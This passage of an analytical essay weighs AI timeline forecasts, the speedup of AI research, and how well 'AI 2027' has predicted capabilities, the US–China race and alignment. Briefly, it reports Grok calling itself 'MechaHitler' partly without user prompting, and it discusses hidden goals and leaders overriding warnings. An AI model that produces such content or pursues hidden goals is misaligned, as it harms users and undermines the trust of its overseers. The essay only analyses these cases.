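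Faster progress on programming then led to earlier forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for coding automation about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. The model that titotal had criticised had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. Lifland now wrote that his estimate seemed better.

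The largest change came three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

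They now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that does AI research better than the best human team. Their simple extrapolations put this milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is less sure, putting the chance of reaching the research milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli doubts that AI explains so much of the acceleration, since a company whose researchers become more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. He calculates that doubling the usual growth in that computing power could raise the pace by 24% without any extra help from AI.

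Tadepalli also distrusts claims by staff that AI makes their work many times faster. By his calculation, if AI really made a company's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of using an older model. He thinks that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

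The sceptics' own forecasting record is poor, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. This is a good reason not to dismiss early dates, though a group that was right about 18 months of steady improvement could still be wrong about an intelligence explosion.

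### Accurate about AI, untested about people

Most of the graded predictions concern what AI can do and how much money and computing power companies have. The predictions about the race have been less accurate. *AI 2027* expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the lead at two months at most. The scenario's "China Wakes Up" section also has the Chinese government bring its AI companies together in mid-2026. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had concluded that this did not seem to have happened.

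The scenario's forecast of the gap between the two countries held up better. It put the best Chinese models six months behind, and the August update found a gap of about four months on a combined benchmark, which it described as a possible underestimate. It therefore looks realistic to assume a close rival, but not yet to assume that the Chinese government has reorganised its industry to win.

Predictions about alignment are even harder to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 AI products would no longer behave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024, unless users encouraged it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a possible counterexample, because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it. Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about hidden goals. A reader of the grading objected that nobody can score a claim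 that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

Correct predictions about capabilities make the whole scenario more likely. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20% chance of very fast progress and, if that progress happened, a 30% chance that leaders would override a warning. The chance of both was 6%. If benchmark scores raise the chance of fast progress to 80%, the chance of both rises to 24%. But the 30% doesn't change, because the scores would look the same whether leaders were going to override the warning or stop.

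The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts can't be used to test that 30% either. Since August 2026, they have described what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. If the milestones arrived late because companies or governments slowed down, the scenario's account of how leaders behave might be wrong even though the forecasts were not.
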